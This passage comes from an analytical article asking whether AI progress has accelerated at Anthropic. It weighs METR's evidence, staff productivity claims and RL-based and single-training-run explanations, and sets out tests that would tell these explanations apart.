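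In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, because respondents gave them little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated the gain in researchers' productivity from code output rather than opinion. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. He notes that colleagues at METR disagree. AI-written code may well be longer than it needs to be, and a researcher who writes experiments twice as fast may still have to wait for the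 computers to run them.

OpenAI's records show that agents help with some research tasks more than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks agents complete on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35% of those that involved launching them. The median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep their best coding agents for three months, which suggests that the agents are valuable but don't come close to replacing compute.

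The public frontier has not accelerated to match. Epoch AI describes the frontier's rise since September 2024 as linear, and its data extend almost a year past the start of Anthropic's break. If AI assistance were now doubling the pace at every leading company, the line would probably bend upwards. However, the frontier excludes unreleased models, and Anthropic may have begun to use agents effectively before its rivals did.

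### The single-jump objection and the replies to it

Rodriguez reports that Toby Ord interprets Anthropic's scores differently. Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord finds that Anthropic progressed only about 1.4 times as fast as before. If the earlier pace was about 13 points a year, as on the public index, the difference between 1.9 and 1.4 times that pace is a jump of about 6.5 points.

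Ord and nostalgebraist both attribute the faster progress to a gain that won't keep recurring at the same rate. But Ord attributes that gain to the size of one model's training run, and nostalgebraist to a new use of RL. A larger run can also be consistent with METR's finding on compute, since a company may reserve its growing capacity for one big model while its total compute grows at the usual rate.

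The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the test scores were just the part Anthropic allowed it to publish. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. That may be a good reason for METR to discount Ord's objection, but readers can't check the evidence themselves.

METR itself raised the possibility that Anthropic was catching up, because Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when compared with other companies' models than with its own past. Anthropic's earlier models may also have been less tuned to the tests than rivals' models. METR also warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a normal pace afterwards look like an acceleration. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it,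 but said he came away convinced.

Anthropic now accepts that it has reached the pace METR describes. According to Rodriguez, the company's latest filing for a stock-market listing says it has crossed its own threshold of two years' progress in one, based on the current pace and what it expects from its next models. This supports METR's finding on speed but doesn't identify the cause.

### What would separate the explanations

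The explanations lead to different forecasts, and they differ in how useful RL compute would be for making them.

| Main cause of the faster pace | What happens once RL's share stops rising | Value of RL compute for forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| RL with lasting returns | Gains continue as RL compute grows with the budget | High |
| The one-time arrival of large-scale RL | The pace falls back towards the earlier rate | High during the catch-up, then much lower |
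| AI-assisted research | The pace stays high or rises further | Low unless combined with a measure of AI's help |
| One unusually large training run | The pace had already fallen back after that model | Lower than that of total training compute |

The most useful figure would be the training compute successive models need to reach the same score. AI-assisted research should make that amount fall faster than before. If RL compute is the main cause, comparing models with equal amounts of RL should remove more of the gain. Anthropic gave METR data on the efficiency of both pretraining and RL, so the company could make this comparison even if outsiders can't.

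Tests like WeirdML would also help, because RL should do little for that kind of work if developers still aren't training for it, while better research methods might improve it along with everything else. METR's index can't show this difference because it concentrates on tasks that are easy to check. A company that adopts large-scale RL late would provide another test. A jump followed by a slowdown in its models' progress would favour nostalgebraist's explanation, particularly if the company's researchers made little use of AI agents.

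The pace of progress over the next year will also provide evidence, but slowly. If Anthropic's old rate was 13 points a year and its new one is 25, forecasts based on the two rates differ by only 6 points after six months, which is less than the 8-point width of Epoch AI's uncertainty range for GPT-5.2 alone. A year of releases would separate the forecasts better, although Anthropic's decision to delay its next pretraining run could slow progress for unrelated reasons.

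A continued fast pace wouldn't rule out RL as an underlying cause, either. Agentic RL helped produce the coding agents that researchers now use. If those agents speed up the search for better algorithms, some of the benefit of RL compute will appear only in later models, including models that receive no more RL than their predecessors. A forecaster who compared each model's score with its own RL compute would then miss part of RL's contribution.
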